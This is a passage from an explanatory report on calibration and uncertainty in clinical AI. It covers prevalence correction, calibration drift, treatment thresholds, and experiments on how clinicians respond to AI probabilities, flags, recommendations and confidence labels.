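The researchers then calibrated the sets with CheXbert, aiming for a 70% chance that a set would contain an acceptable report, and checked the results against the radiologists' verdicts. One method reached 75% to 76% but kept more than nine of the ten reports on average, so it barely narrowed the doctor's choice. Another kept about five and reached 67% to 68%. With a stricter CheXbert threshold, neither method could produce a valid set. The radiologists judged the cases they had time for, not a random sample, so the exact rates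 may not hold elsewhere. But the guarantee covers only the definition of "acceptable" used in calibration, and here that definition had little to do with clinical quality.

Research on these methods has grown quickly. Vazquez and Facelli (2022), in *Conformal Prediction in Clinical Medical Sciences*, found 14 papers on clinical uses, most of which had no input from practising clinicians. Ashby and colleagues found 106 papers on language models alone, in medicine and other fields. Only 19% of the models in those papers were closed commercial ones, and none came from Anthropic. Methods that used only a model's answers tended to do better than those that used its token probabilities, which helps hospitals whose supplier doesn't provide the probabilities.

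### Moving a model to another setting

A risk estimate that is calibrated in one place can be far too high where the disease is rarer, as in the example of the GP's surgery. A model built in a clinic where 20% of patients have the disease might correctly give a 50% risk for a particular set of findings. The table compares patients with those findings in the clinic and in a practice where 5% have the disease, with 1,000 patients in each place.

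| | Where 20% have the disease | Where 5% have it |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 200 | 50 |
| … who show these findings (20%) | 40 | 10 |
| Patients without the disease | 800 | 950 |
| … who show these findings (5%) | 40 | 47.5 |
| Risk for a patient with these findings | 40 / 80 = 50% | 10 / 57.5 = 17% |

The general correction follows from Bayes' rule. If π₀ is the share of patients with the disease in the old setting and π₁ the share in the new one, then:

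new odds = old odds × [π₁ / (1 − π₁)] / [π₀ / (1 − π₀)]

Here the corrected odds are 1 × 0.0526 / 0.25 = 0.21, or a risk of 17%. In log-odds, the correction adds the same amount to every figure, so it is Platt scaling with b fixed at 1. A hospital that doesn't know the two rates can estimate that amount from its own marked cases.

The correction assumes that, in both places, 20% of patients with the disease and 5% of those without it show the findings. This often fails because patients in a specialist clinic tend to have more advanced disease and clearer signs. If only 10% of patients with the disease in the second practice showed these findings, the risk would be 5 / 52.5, or about 10%.

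Another difficulty is that nobody knows π₀ for a general-purpose language model. Such a model learned from textbooks, case reports and web pages, where rare diseases appear far more often than they do among patients. A hospital would first have to calibrate the model on a population with a known disease rate.

Sharma, Patel and colleagues propose a method that assesses how well a patient fits each candidate diagnosis separately from the diagnosis's starting probability. A language model writes imaginary patient descriptions for each diagnosis, and software measures how closely they resemble the real patient. The software then combines the result with the starting probability, which a clinician can supply, so a GP and a specialist could enter different values for the same patient. On published case reports covering seven diagnoses, the resulting figures separated right from wrong classifications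 with an AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.76 for the model's own option probabilities. The result still depends on how realistic the imaginary patients are, and the tests used models of only 7 to 8 billion parameters.

### Calibration drift

*Calibration drift* is the gap that can develop between a model's confidence figures and actual outcomes as conditions at a hospital change. For example, the patients may get older, a new treatment may prevent some complications, or a laboratory may change its test.

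*Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury* (Davis and colleagues, 2017) is an early hospital example. The researchers built seven models from 2003 admissions to US veterans' hospitals and followed their predictions of sudden kidney damage for nine years. Discrimination remained stable, but all seven models came to overestimate the risk, largely because kidney injury had become less common.

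If the rate of kidney injury falls from 10% to 6% and the findings remain equally strong evidence of it, the prevalence formula gives a risk of about 20% for a patient whom the model still puts at 30%. The model still ranks patients in the same order of risk, so a hospital that monitored only the AUROC would miss the error.

A better check compares the number of predicted events with the number that occurred. Suppose the model gives 500 patients an average risk of 10%, and 30 develop kidney injury instead of the expected 50. Chance alone would usually produce a difference of about 7 either way, so a shortfall of 20 is strong evidence of drift. The check is slow for long-term outcomes, because nobody can fully test a ten-year risk until ten years have passed.

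Successful treatment can also look like drift. If doctors respond to a high risk figure by stopping a harmful drug, fewer patients develop kidney injury and the model's figures appear too high. Recalibrating on those outcomes would lower the figures for the next patients, whose risk is high because they are still taking the drug. The hospital has to decide whether the figure means the risk with usual care or the risk if nobody acts, and choose calibration cases to match.

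Answer confidence drifts as well. Models are less accurate on recent guidance, so a 90% confidence figure that was correct for last year's questions may be too high once several guidelines have changed. A supplier can also replace the model without changing the product name, and a correction rule fitted to the old model may not suit the new one. Someone has to keep marking new answers against current guidance to detect either problem.

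A probability therefore needs a validity date of its own. A complete label for the kidney example might read:

> The risk of acute kidney injury during this admission is 20%, based on blood results from 1 December 2026. The risk model was calibrated on this hospital's admissions from January to June 2026, and its predictions were last compared with outcomes in October 2026.

The first date matters because the patient can change faster than the model does. In *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, Scridon, Halațiu and Cozac (2026) propose that estimates for heart rhythm drugs should change with the patient's heart and organ function. A risk estimate based on Monday's blood test may be out of date by Wednesday, even if the calibration is perfect.

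### Joining age and confidence

The two labels can sometimes yield a single figure. Suppose a hospital keeps a library of answers that a model wrote three years ago from guidelines that were new at the time. An answer was 90% likely to be right when the model wrote it. The advice behind it is 81% likely to be still valid, which is roughly the three-year figure for the Spanish recommendations. The chance that the answer is right today is then:

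0.90 × 0.81 = 0.729, or about 73%

The full formula shows what this calculation assumes:

P(right now) = P(right then) × P(still valid, if right then) + P(wrong then) × P(right now, if wrong then)

The short version omits the last part because it assumes that wrong answers stay wrong. That is usually reasonable, but a model could have recommended a treatment before the guideline did.

It also assumes that right answers are as likely to have expired as wrong ones. In practice they may be less likely to, because models do best on advice that has stood for years, and such advice may also be slower to change. If nothing is known about how correctness and expiry are related, the chance that the answer was right and is still valid could be anywhere from 71% (0.90 + 0.81 − 1) to 81%. Treating them as independent gives a result near the low, cautious end of that range.

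The 81% also has to measure what the doctor wants to know. New evidence rarely reversed the Spanish recommendations that needed updating, so 73% is probably too low for a doctor deciding whether to give the drug at all. In a fast-moving field, 73% could be far too high.

It is easy to count the effect of age twice. If the developer measured the 90% by marking the old answers against today's guidelines, that figure already includes the effect, and it should not be multiplied by 0.81 as well. The label has to show which guidelines the markers used.

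The survival figure is only a substitute for checking whether the advice still holds. If someone confirmed after two years that it did, the chance that it survives the third year is about 95%, and the product rises to about 85%. If the register shows that a newer edition has reversed the advice, the product no longer applies and the system should withdraw the answer.

The formula applies only to answer confidence. Multiplying the breathless patient's 12% risk of embolism by 81% would give about 10%, which isn't a meaningful probability. An old calibration might underestimate her risk as easily as overestimate it, and the remedy is to recalibrate the model.

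## The difference between a probability and a directive

Suppose the breathless patient's 12% risk of pulmonary embolism is perfectly calibrated. Her doctor still has to decide what to do about it, and another patient with the same 12% might need different treatment. A directive such as "start an anticoagulant" skips that step. (US regulators of medical software also use the word "directive", in a legal sense of their own.)

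### The action threshold

Anticoagulants stop a clot from growing but can cause serious bleeding. Suppose the hospital can't do a D-dimer test or a scan until morning, and the doctor has to choose between starting an anticoagulant now and waiting. In 1975 two American physicians, Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer, worked out how likely a disease has to be before treatment is the better choice. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, set out the derivation, which begins by giving a value to each of four results:

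| | Has an embolism | Has no embolism |
|---|---|---|
| Treated | U₁ | U₂ |
| Not treated | U₃ | U₄ |

The benefit of treating someone with the disease is B = U₁ − U₃. The harm of treating someone without it is H = U₄ − U₂. If the probability of disease is p, treatment is the better choice when:

p × B > (1 − p) × H

Rearranging this gives the *action threshold*:

p > H / (H + B)

Suppose B is 9 and H is 1 for the 44-year-old woman, who has never had a serious bleed. These values are invented, and only their ratio matters. Her threshold is 1/10, or 10%, so the doctor should treat her. Of 100 patients like her, 12 would gain 9 units each and 88 would lose 1 unit each, a net gain of 20.

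Suppose a man has the same 12% risk but recently had a bleeding stomach ulcer, which raises H to 3. His threshold is 3/12, or 25%. Treating 100 patients like him would produce a net loss of 156 units, so the doctor should not treat him on the basis of the 12% risk alone.

The doctor can usually test first. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer derived two probability thresholds for this choice. The doctor should neither test nor treat below the lower threshold, and should treat without testing above the higher one. Between them, the doctor should test and base treatment on the result. A D-dimer test is cheap and safe, so 12% probably falls between the two thresholds for both patients, which fits the US guideline's advice to test first.

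#### When patients fear different things

Djulbegovic and colleagues warn that the 1975 formula gives the wrong result if the same event counts both as the disease and as the harm that treatment prevents. Their example is a trial of the anticoagulant rivaroxaban in people already treated for a clot for 6 to 12 months. Another clot formed in 7.1% of those who took a placebo and 1.3% of those who took rivaroxaban, a relative reduction of 81.2%. But rivaroxaban also caused bleeding in an extra 4.8% of patients.

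With these numbers, the 1975 formula suggests continuing the drug only if the doctor is at least 83% sure of the diagnosis, which no guideline panel recommends. The diagnosis was never in doubt, because everyone in the trial had already had a clot. The doctor needs to know how likely *another* clot has to be:

threshold = w × 0.048 / 0.812

Here w is how bad the patient considers a bleed to be, compared with a clot.

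| The patient's view of a bleed | Continue the drug if the risk of another clot is above |
|---|---|
| As bad as a clot | 5.9% |
| Three-quarters as bad, the typical view | 4.4% |
| One twenty-second as bad | 0.3% |

A patient with a 5% risk of another clot should continue treatment if he holds the typical view, and stop if he considers a clot and a bleed equally bad. Some patients wouldn't accept any extra bleeding to avoid a clot. In the embolism example, B likewise has to measure something like deaths from an untreated embolism, because the 12% already accounts for the embolism itself.

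### The case for stopping at the probability

A system that prints "start an anticoagulant" at a risk of 12% uses a treatment threshold of 12% or less, which is right only if the benefit is at least 7.3 times the harm (88/12). That is true for the woman, whose ratio is 9, but not for the man, whose ratio is 3. A doctor who sees only the directive can't tell that it depends on this assumption.

*Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers*, a 2026 paper on screening for opioid misuse, does the same calculation for cut-offs. Using a cut-off of 10% means treating a missed case as nine times as bad as an unnecessary intervention. At 25% the ratio is 3, and at 50% the two errors count equally. The best model also depended on the cut-off, with one performing better below about 18% and another above it. A developer can therefore make part of the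 value judgement by selecting a model.

The argument for giving clinicians a probability and nothing more runs as follows:

1. Action thresholds differ between patients.
2. The model doesn't know a particular patient's threshold.
3. The clinician can find it out.
4. The model should therefore state the probability and leave the decision to the clinician.

The first premise is true but often makes no difference. If plausible thresholds for a treatment run from 10% to 25%, the doctor should treat nearly every patient whose probability is 60% and almost none whose probability is 2%. A directive that repeats a strong guideline recommendation also leaves out little, since nearly all informed patients would follow it. The premise matters when the probability falls between the lowest and highest plausible thresholds, or when the recommendation is weak.

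The second premise holds for a model that sees only blood results, but a chatbot can ask questions. It could ask the man about past bleeding and how many bleeds he would accept to avoid one clot, then calculate his threshold. His answer might depend on how the chatbot worded the question. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (2026) points out that people judge the same medical treatment differently depending on whether it is described positively or negatively. Doctors face this problem too, but a popular chatbot could repeat one slanted question to thousands of patients. If the system printed the recorded preference and the resulting threshold, the doctor could at least check them with the patient. A capable model could then give a directive as well as a probability without hiding the value judgement.

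Patients may not want an AI system to suggest a diagnosis to their doctor. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* (2026), potential patients trusted a doctor's decision less when an AI system had already suggested a diagnosis than when it had supplied only analyses or images. Some worried that a wrong suggestion would bias the doctor.

The third premise depends on clinicians having the time to discuss the decision with patients and the habit of using thresholds. *The arc of uncertainty across clinicians' interactions with AI* (Hunton, The and Ilgen, 2026) lists lack of time, heavy workload and lack of sleep among the conditions that make clinicians worse at noticing an AI error. The same conditions leave little room for a talk about bleeds and clots. Djulbegovic and colleagues add that few clinicians use the threshold model at the bedside. They suspect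 that doctors act on differing thresholds of their own, which would explain some of the variation in medical practice. If so, leaving the decision to the clinician may just replace the developer's threshold with the doctor's, without considering the patient's.

### How well clinicians estimate probabilities

*How do physicians decide to treat* (2014) divides a treatment decision into two tasks: estimating the probability of disease, and weighing the benefits of treatment against its harms. Clinicians do the first badly. For *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing* (2021), Morgan, Pineles and colleagues gave US primary care practitioners four short cases and asked how likely the disease was before a test, after a positive result and after a negative one. The table shows the median answers of the 553 practitioners who completed the survey and,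 in brackets, the ranges an expert panel derived from published evidence.

| Condition | Before the test | After a positive result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 80% (25–42%) | 95% (46–65%) | 50% (10–19%) |
| Breast cancer | 5% (0.2–0.3%) | 50% (3–9%) | 5% (below 0.05%) |
| Poor blood supply to the heart | 10% (1–4.4%) | 70% (2–11%) | 5% (0.43–2.5%) |
| Urinary tract infection | 20% (0–1%) | 80% (0–8.3%) | 5% (0–0.11%) |

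Most of the error came from the starting estimates in the first column. The practitioners adjusted their estimates about correctly for a urine culture and for a clear chest X-ray, but they had started far too high. They overreacted to a positive heart stress test, and a normal mammogram didn't change the median estimate at all.

Printing a calibrated probability would replace the estimate that clinicians get most wrong, but another question in the survey shows that supplying numbers isn't enough. In that question, a disease affects 1 person in 1,000, and a test finds every case but also gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. Of 1,000 people, the one with the disease and about 50 without it will test positive. A positive result therefore means a 2% chance of disease, but the median answer was 95%. Doctors could make a similar mistake when updating a printed 12% after the next test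 result, so the software should recalculate the figure itself.

Clinicians who expect high probabilities could also misread an accurate low one. A doctor who thinks of typical pneumonia as 80% likely might be reassured by a correct estimate of 30% and withhold antibiotics that the patient needs.

It is harder to tell how many of the practitioners' treatment decisions were wrong. After a clear chest X-ray, 72.5% would still have given antibiotics for pneumonia. They may have been right: if missing pneumonia is nine times as bad as giving unnecessary antibiotics, treatment is justified above a 10% risk of pneumonia, and the evidence-based estimate is 10–19%. It is harder to defend treating a man who has a positive urine culture but no pain or difficulty urinating, as 71% would have done.

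Just over half of the practitioners were still in training, and many worked in academic hospitals, where serious disease is more common. But fully qualified doctors did little better. One participant told the researchers that estimating probability "isn't how you do medicine". AHRQ, a US government health agency, reports that medical students may learn about test accuracy but get little training in using probabilities with patients.

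### Turning uncertainty into a response

Zikos, Chandrasekaran and Sha (2026), in *CURE-AI*, reject the argument's conclusion. They hold that an uncertainty figure is meaningless until someone connects it to the clinical situation, and that the system should help by turning it into one of five responses:

| Situation | Response |
|---|---|
| Specific information is missing | Ask for that test or record |
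| The data are complete, but patients naturally vary | Accept the uncertainty and order no more tests |
| A wrong decision could do serious harm | Leave the decision to the clinician |
| The model disagrees with a mandatory protocol | Withhold the output, or show the clinician the conflict if following the protocol looks risky |
| There are too few measurements over time | Wait and reassess |

The paper's invented case is a 65-year-old with diabetes who arrives at the hospital mildly confused. The model estimates that high blood sugar is probable, but the patient's glucose monitor hasn't sent its readings and a blood panel is missing. The system therefore makes no treatment recommendation and requests both. Later, with complete data, it still can't predict exactly how the patient will respond to insulin, but it advises against further tests because they wouldn't help.

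CURE-AI addresses a weakness of bare probabilities, which don't show whether more information would help. Asking for a missing blood test is also a fairly harmless directive, since few patients would object to the test.

The framework is weaker on values. Its rule for missing information applies whenever uncertainty is high and something is missing. Pauker and Kassirer's two thresholds also account for whether a test could change the treatment. If it couldn't, the test is pointless, however high the uncertainty. The rule on serious harm multiplies the uncertainty by the severity of the consequences and compares the result with a limit. Each hospital sets that limit, and might set a higher one for specialists than for junior doctors. None of the five rules uses the patient's own preferences, so the hospital makes the value judgement instead of the developer, and the patient still has no say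 in it.

CURE-AI has also not yet been tested. Zikos and colleagues predict that clinicians who use such a system will order fewer inappropriate tests or break fewer protocols than those who use an ordinary one, and they would count the failure of this prediction as evidence against CURE-AI.

### Instructions compared with flags

*Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people follow AI advice less when it describes a risk than when it recommends an action. Between May and December 2021, the researchers recruited 438 clinicians from US and Canadian hospitals and 516 lay people. Each participant read eight summaries of calls to a fictional crisis hotline, all about men in a mental health emergency, and chose between sending medical help and calling the police. The instructions were to call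 the police only if the man might turn violent. The researchers randomly varied whether a summary described the man as white or African-American, and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim.

One group of participants had no AI advice. The other four received advice from GPT-2, an early language model. Two of these groups used a version that the researchers had deliberately biased to suggest the police more often for African-American and Muslim men, and two used an unbiased version. For each version, one group saw an instruction ("our model thinks you should call for police help"). The other saw a flag ("our model has flagged this call for risk of violence"), or no flag if the model favoured medical help.

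The next table gives the odds ratios for calling the police, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. A ratio above 1 means participants called the police more often for African-American men than for white men, or for Muslim men than for men whose religion the summary didn't mention.

| Advice | Clinicians, African-American men | Clinicians, Muslim men | Lay people, African-American men | Lay people, Muslim men |
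|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 (0.60–1.17) | 0.85 (0.60–1.20) | 1.10 (0.81–1.50) | 0.73 (0.53–1.01) |
| Unbiased instruction | 0.72 (0.50–1.04) | 0.98 (0.67–1.44) | 0.89 (0.66–1.20) | 1.07 (0.79–1.46) |
| Biased instruction | 1.54 (1.06–2.25) | 1.49 (1.01–2.21) | 1.55 (1.13–2.11) | 1.72 (1.24–2.38) |
| Unbiased flag | 0.99 (0.69–1.41) | 1.01 (0.70–1.47) | 1.14 (0.82–1.58) | 0.78 (0.56–1.10) |
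| Biased flag | 1.12 (0.76–1.65) | 0.79 (0.53–1.18) | 1.02 (0.73–1.42) | 0.83 (0.58–1.17) |

Only the biased instructions produced a clear disparity, and clinical experience gave no obvious protection against it. An odds ratio of 1.54 means that if clinicians would call the police for half of the white men, they would do so for about 61% of African-American men in the same circumstances.

Adam and colleagues also measured how much a suggestion to call the police raised the odds that participants did so:

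| Advice | Clinicians | Lay people |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased instruction | 2.74 (1.76–4.25) | 2.87 (1.95–4.21) |
| Biased instruction | 2.82 (1.81–4.40) | 3.82 (2.66–5.48) |
| Unbiased flag | 1.57 (1.04–2.38) | 1.18 (0.80–1.73) |
| Biased flag | 0.87 (0.57–1.33) | 0.99 (0.69–1.43) |

This second table is the stronger evidence. The researchers analysed each group separately, and the published intervals are wide enough that the difference between 1.54 and 1.12 for African-American men could be chance. The difference between 2.82 and 0.87 is much too large to be chance, so people followed flags less than they followed instructions.

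That isn't always an advantage. Clinicians also seemed to follow the unbiased model less when it used flags (1.57 against 2.74), though the difference might be due to chance. The study measured whom participants sent, not whether they chose correctly, so it can't show that flags led to better decisions overall.

No participant in Adam and colleagues' experiment saw a numerical probability, so it also leaves open how people respond to one. Adam and colleagues consider risk scores similar to flags, since both describe a risk without recommending an action. But a flag already contains a cut-off, so a participant who sees one can't tell a 51% risk of violence from a 95% risk. Finding out whether a percentage persuades people more or less than a flag would require experiments that show clinicians actual figures.

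#### A later result that points the other way

The study seems to have no direct replication. In the closest later experiment, less prescriptive advice did worse. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues gave 228 US critical care physicians up to six difficult cases based on real patients (*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, 2026). For each case, the physicians chose among 14 to 16 combinations of fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. Five experts had already rated every option. The researchers randomly assigned each physician to one of three kinds of AI advice and withheld the advice on one case.

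| Advice | Physicians chose an optimal treatment | Expected if they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

A single recommendation led to significantly better choices than a list of options to avoid, though no kind of advice differed significantly from no advice. The recommendations were often poor. Physicians seem to have improved on them by choosing a similar treatment, for example by accepting the advice on fluids and changing the drugs. Several wrote that the advice made them reconsider the case. Six participants, five of them in the group shown options to consider, were confused or uncomfortable when the AI suggested very different treatments. One complained of "opposing recommendations with similar confidence".

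The single recommendation also caused some over-reliance. Physicians chose exactly the recommended treatment in 26.8% of decisions, compared with 8.0% when they had no advice, and the increase wasn't clearly smaller when the advice was poor.

The two studies conflict less than they appear to. A physician with 16 options can accept part of a recommendation, but Adam and colleagues' participants could only follow or reject it. "Options to avoid" is also a directive, though a negative one. Sivaraman and colleagues give good reason to doubt that less prescriptive advice is always safer, but none of their three groups received a probability alone, which is what the argument for probabilities recommends.

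#### Adding a recommendation to a probability

Bail hearings in Kentucky offer a clean comparison of a prediction with and without a recommendation. Judges there already had an algorithm's estimate of the risk that a defendant would miss court or be arrested again. In June 2011, the state began recommending that judges not require money bail from defendants at low or moderate risk. The risk calculation stayed the same. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) found that lenient decisions for these defendants rose by about 50%.

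Part of that rise occurred because the new policy also required judges to consider the risk levels, which they had previously used in about 80% of cases. After allowing for this, Albright estimates that the recommendation itself increased lenient decisions by 30–40% for defendants just below the "high risk" line. This is probably because a judge who followed the recommendation can share the blame with whoever designed it if a released defendant commits a crime.

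Doctors may have a similar incentive. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026) tested this with a hypothetical cancer patient who was harmed after her doctor accepted or rejected an AI system's advice on chemotherapy. A doctor who believes following the advice is legally safer has a reason to follow it even when the patient's threshold supports a different choice. A probability alone gives the doctor less legal protection because it contains no advice to follow.

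### How a probability becomes a directive again

A hospital can turn a probability into a directive, most obviously through an alert. Suppose the software shows a warning whenever the risk of embolism reaches 10%. The man with the ulcer triggers it at 12%, although his own threshold is 25%. If the alert leaves out the 12% figure, his doctor can't tell that his risk is barely above the alert's cutoff.

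Dividing the figures into bands has a similar effect. In Kentucky, Albright used the boundary between "low" and "moderate" risk to estimate how often judges had relied on the levels. Defendants just above and just below it had the same recommendation and almost the same score, but judges' decisions shifted at the boundary, apparently because of the word "moderate".

Colour could also make a probability read as a directive, though the evidence is thinner. *Human-Centered design requirements for clinical decision support in cardiac surgery perfusion* (2026) reports that the specialists who run heart-lung machines during surgery preferred a decision tree to a probability chart and suggested colour coding to highlight the relevant path. Users could easily read a highlighted path as the recommended one. The study recorded what users liked, so it can't show how much colour would change their decisions.

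With language models, the greater risk is the prose around the number. Hunton and colleagues write that older tools typically gave a single fixed output, such as a risk score, whereas language models usually present their answers as definitive recommendations. If a model writes "12%, so she needs treatment tonight", everything after the number is a directive. Even "high risk: 12%" pushes the reader towards acting, and "88% likely not to have an embolism" pushes the reader away from it.

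A developer could reduce these effects by printing the threshold along with the probability. For the night without tests, using the invented values from above, the output might read:

> The estimated probability of pulmonary embolism is 12%. If no test is available, treatment is expected to do more good than harm when the probability is above 10% for a patient with no history of serious bleeding, or above 25% for a patient with a recent bleeding ulcer.

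Someone still had to choose the 10% and 25% figures, but the doctor can see both, ask the patient about bleeding, and disagree with either.

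## What clinicians do when shown uncertainty

Adam and colleagues' participants saw an instruction or a flag, but no number. In later experiments, people have seen percentages, coloured lights and charts of the alternatives. The most useful of these experiments separate cases where the AI was right from those where it was wrong, because a label can improve decisions in one group and worsen them in the other.

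### A traffic light beside ChatGPT's advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a trial run in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, measured the harm from erroneous AI advice, which an uncertainty label would have to prevent. Although all 44 physicians had training in using AI, those who saw ChatGPT advice containing errors scored 14.0 points lower on diagnostic reasoning than those who saw error-free advice.

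The same team then tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026). They gave 72 AI-trained physicians six written cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which the physicians could open or ignore, and planted a clinically significant error in the advice for three of the cases. One randomly chosen group saw only the advice. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical test sets and, below it, a confidence rating for that piece of advice, shown as a number and a coloured light.

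The rating was the average of confidence ratings from Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. The trial's entry on ClinicalTrials.Veeva gives the rules for the light:

| Light | Average confidence in the advice |
|---|---|
| Red | Below ChatGPT's accuracy on the test sets |
| Orange | At or above that accuracy, but below 100% |
| Green | 100% |

If ChatGPT's test accuracy were 85% (an invented figure), advice rated 86% and advice rated 99% would both get an orange light, and clinicians could tell them apart only by the number.

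The physicians who saw the ratings scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). According to Syfrah (2026), a website that reproduces the trial's registration, a physician could earn up to 18 points per case for the final diagnosis and fewer points for plausible alternatives, findings that supported or opposed each one, and sensible next steps. The difference in scores is therefore not the share of wrong advice they rejected.

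The 7.6-point gain is also an average across cases with right and wrong advice. If the ratings made no difference when the advice was right, they added about 15 points when it was wrong, close to the 14.0 points lost to errors in the earlier trial. If red lights also made physicians reject some good advice and lose 5 points in those cases, the gain on wrong advice was about 20. Both would average 7.6, so the overall result doesn't show how many points, if any, physicians lost because of the label when ChatGPT was right.

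The planted errors may also have made the label look more reliable than it is. Other strong models can probably spot a deliberately inserted error more easily than one that a model makes itself, since models tend to share blind spots. The trial is good evidence that physicians respond to a useful warning, but weaker evidence that current models can supply one in practice.

Of the two additions, the rating for each case probably accounted for most of the effect. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026) reports an experiment that compared five ways of describing an AI system's performance. Its 272 participants may not have been clinicians. Describing how the system had performed on earlier cases like the current one improved decisions, but stating its overall accuracy did not.

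### Percentages on breast scans

Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, had 28 US radiologists, oncologists and other breast cancer staff judge whether ultrasound images showed healthy tissue, a benign tumour or a malignant one. They judged ten images without AI and ten with an AI's diagnosis. For another 30 images, they also saw the probability the AI gave each option, and some of these images had the suspected tumour marked. The AI was right 81% of the time.

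The researchers called a prediction "low confidence" if its top percentage was below 90%. They compared both the low-confidence predictions and the rest with the images that had a diagnosis but no percentage.

| Outcome | Low confidence | High confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI (five-point scale) | −0.16 | +0.10, possibly chance |
| Agreement with the AI (five-point scale) | −0.19 | +0.11, possibly chance |
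| Time per image (baseline 0.26) | +0.13 | No clear change |

Low confidence percentages made participants more cautious, although the shifts in trust and agreement were less than a fifth of a point. The change in time looks larger, at half the baseline, but the paper doesn't give the unit. Its results don't support the abstract's claim that high confidence "substantially increased trust".

The effect on accuracy is less clear. The paper reports a significant drop of 1.5 percentage points with high confidence and a non-significant drop of 8.7 points with low confidence, but these two figures were probably swapped. For the other outcomes, the p-values imply almost the same standard error for the effects of high and low confidence. For accuracy, they imply a standard error about 30 times smaller for high confidence than for low. Swapping the two drops makes the standard errors almost equal,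 as they are for the other outcomes. If the figures were swapped, high confidence went with a substantial drop of 8.7 points.

Rezaeian and colleagues attribute the drop to over-reliance, which is plausible given that the AI was wrong on about one image in five. But every participant went through the stages in the same order, and the researchers didn't randomise the percentages. The images with high percentages may have differed from the others in ways unrelated to the label.

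The experiment also recorded only the diagnosis, so it couldn't measure the main use of a percentage, which is to help doctors decide what to do next. If an image is 85% likely to show a benign tumour and 14% likely to show a malignant one, "benign" is the best single answer, but a doctor who weighs the figures would probably order a biopsy.

### Checking pills against a histogram

In Lester, Rowell and colleagues' *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (2025), 30 US pharmacists compared photographs of filled pill bottles with reference images and accepted or rejected each bottle. Each pharmacist checked 100 bottles alone and 100 with AI advice. Half of the pharmacists saw ticks showing whether the pill's imprint, colour, shape and score line matched. The other half also saw a histogram showing the probability of each drug the pill might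 be. The table shows how often the pharmacists decided correctly.

| Situation | No AI | Ticks only | Ticks and histogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI rightly rejects a misfilled bottle | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| AI wrongly approves a misfilled bottle | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| AI rightly approves a correct bottle | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| AI wrongly rejects a correct bottle | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |
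| All bottles | 91.3% | 94.2% | 93.1% |

Lester and colleagues conclude that the histogram protected pharmacists against bad advice to approve a misfilled bottle, but they have very little evidence for this. Each pharmacist saw only two such bottles, which makes 30 decisions per group, so the accuracy rates of 83.3% and 76.7% represent 25 and 23 correct decisions.

The evidence that the histogram reduced over-reliance on false alarms is somewhat better. Each group made 240 decisions about correct bottles that the AI had rejected, and the histogram group accepted the bottle 12 more times than the other group. Both groups still did worse on these bottles than pharmacists without AI.

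The third row, which covers most of the bottles, shows the histogram's drawback. When the AI rightly approved a bottle, the histogram group rejected 5.9% of them and the group given plain advice rejected 0.8%. Each rejection would mean a needless second check. Pharmacists without AI rejected 5.4% of correct bottles, so here the histogram mainly cancelled the saving from plain advice rather than adding work.

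Whether this is a good trade depends on how common misfilled bottles are. They made up 24% of the bottles in the experiment. Suppose instead that 15 in every 1,000 are misfilled, that the AI judges every bottle correctly and that pharmacists behave as they did in the experiment. Per 1,000 bottles, pharmacists shown the histogram instead of plain advice would catch about 0.65 more misfilled bottles (4.3% of 15) and cause about 50 more needless checks (5.1% of 985), or nearly 80 checks for each extra error caught. That may be worth it for a blood thinner but not for a vitamin tablet. Pharmacists would probably reject fewer bottles, though, if they knew almost all were correct.

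The pharmacists decided 0.3 to 1.9 seconds faster with the histogram than with ticks alone, depending on the situation. But the histogram group was also about seven years younger on average, which could account for some of the difference.

### When the AI declines to answer

A developer who worries that clinicians will follow wrong AI predictions could hide the uncertain ones. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* with 259 clinicians in nine US states. Each clinician read nine cases of patients hospitalized with acute respiratory failure, estimated how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were, and decided whether to treat each one.

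The first three cases came without AI. For the other six, the AI gave each disease a score from 0 to 100 on a coloured bar that ran from "unlikely" to "likely", with 50 as the cut-off for a positive diagnosis. Half of these cases included at least one score that the researchers had classed as potentially harmful, nearly always because it was on the wrong side of 50. One randomly chosen group saw all the scores, while the other saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the potentially harmful ones.

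On the affected diseases, clinicians chose the right treatment 62% of the time without AI and 50% of the time when they saw the wrong score. The score shifted treatment decisions towards the AI's mistake even though it came with no recommendation. The coloured bar and the cut-off may have contributed, since they make a score of 55 look almost like a definite answer.

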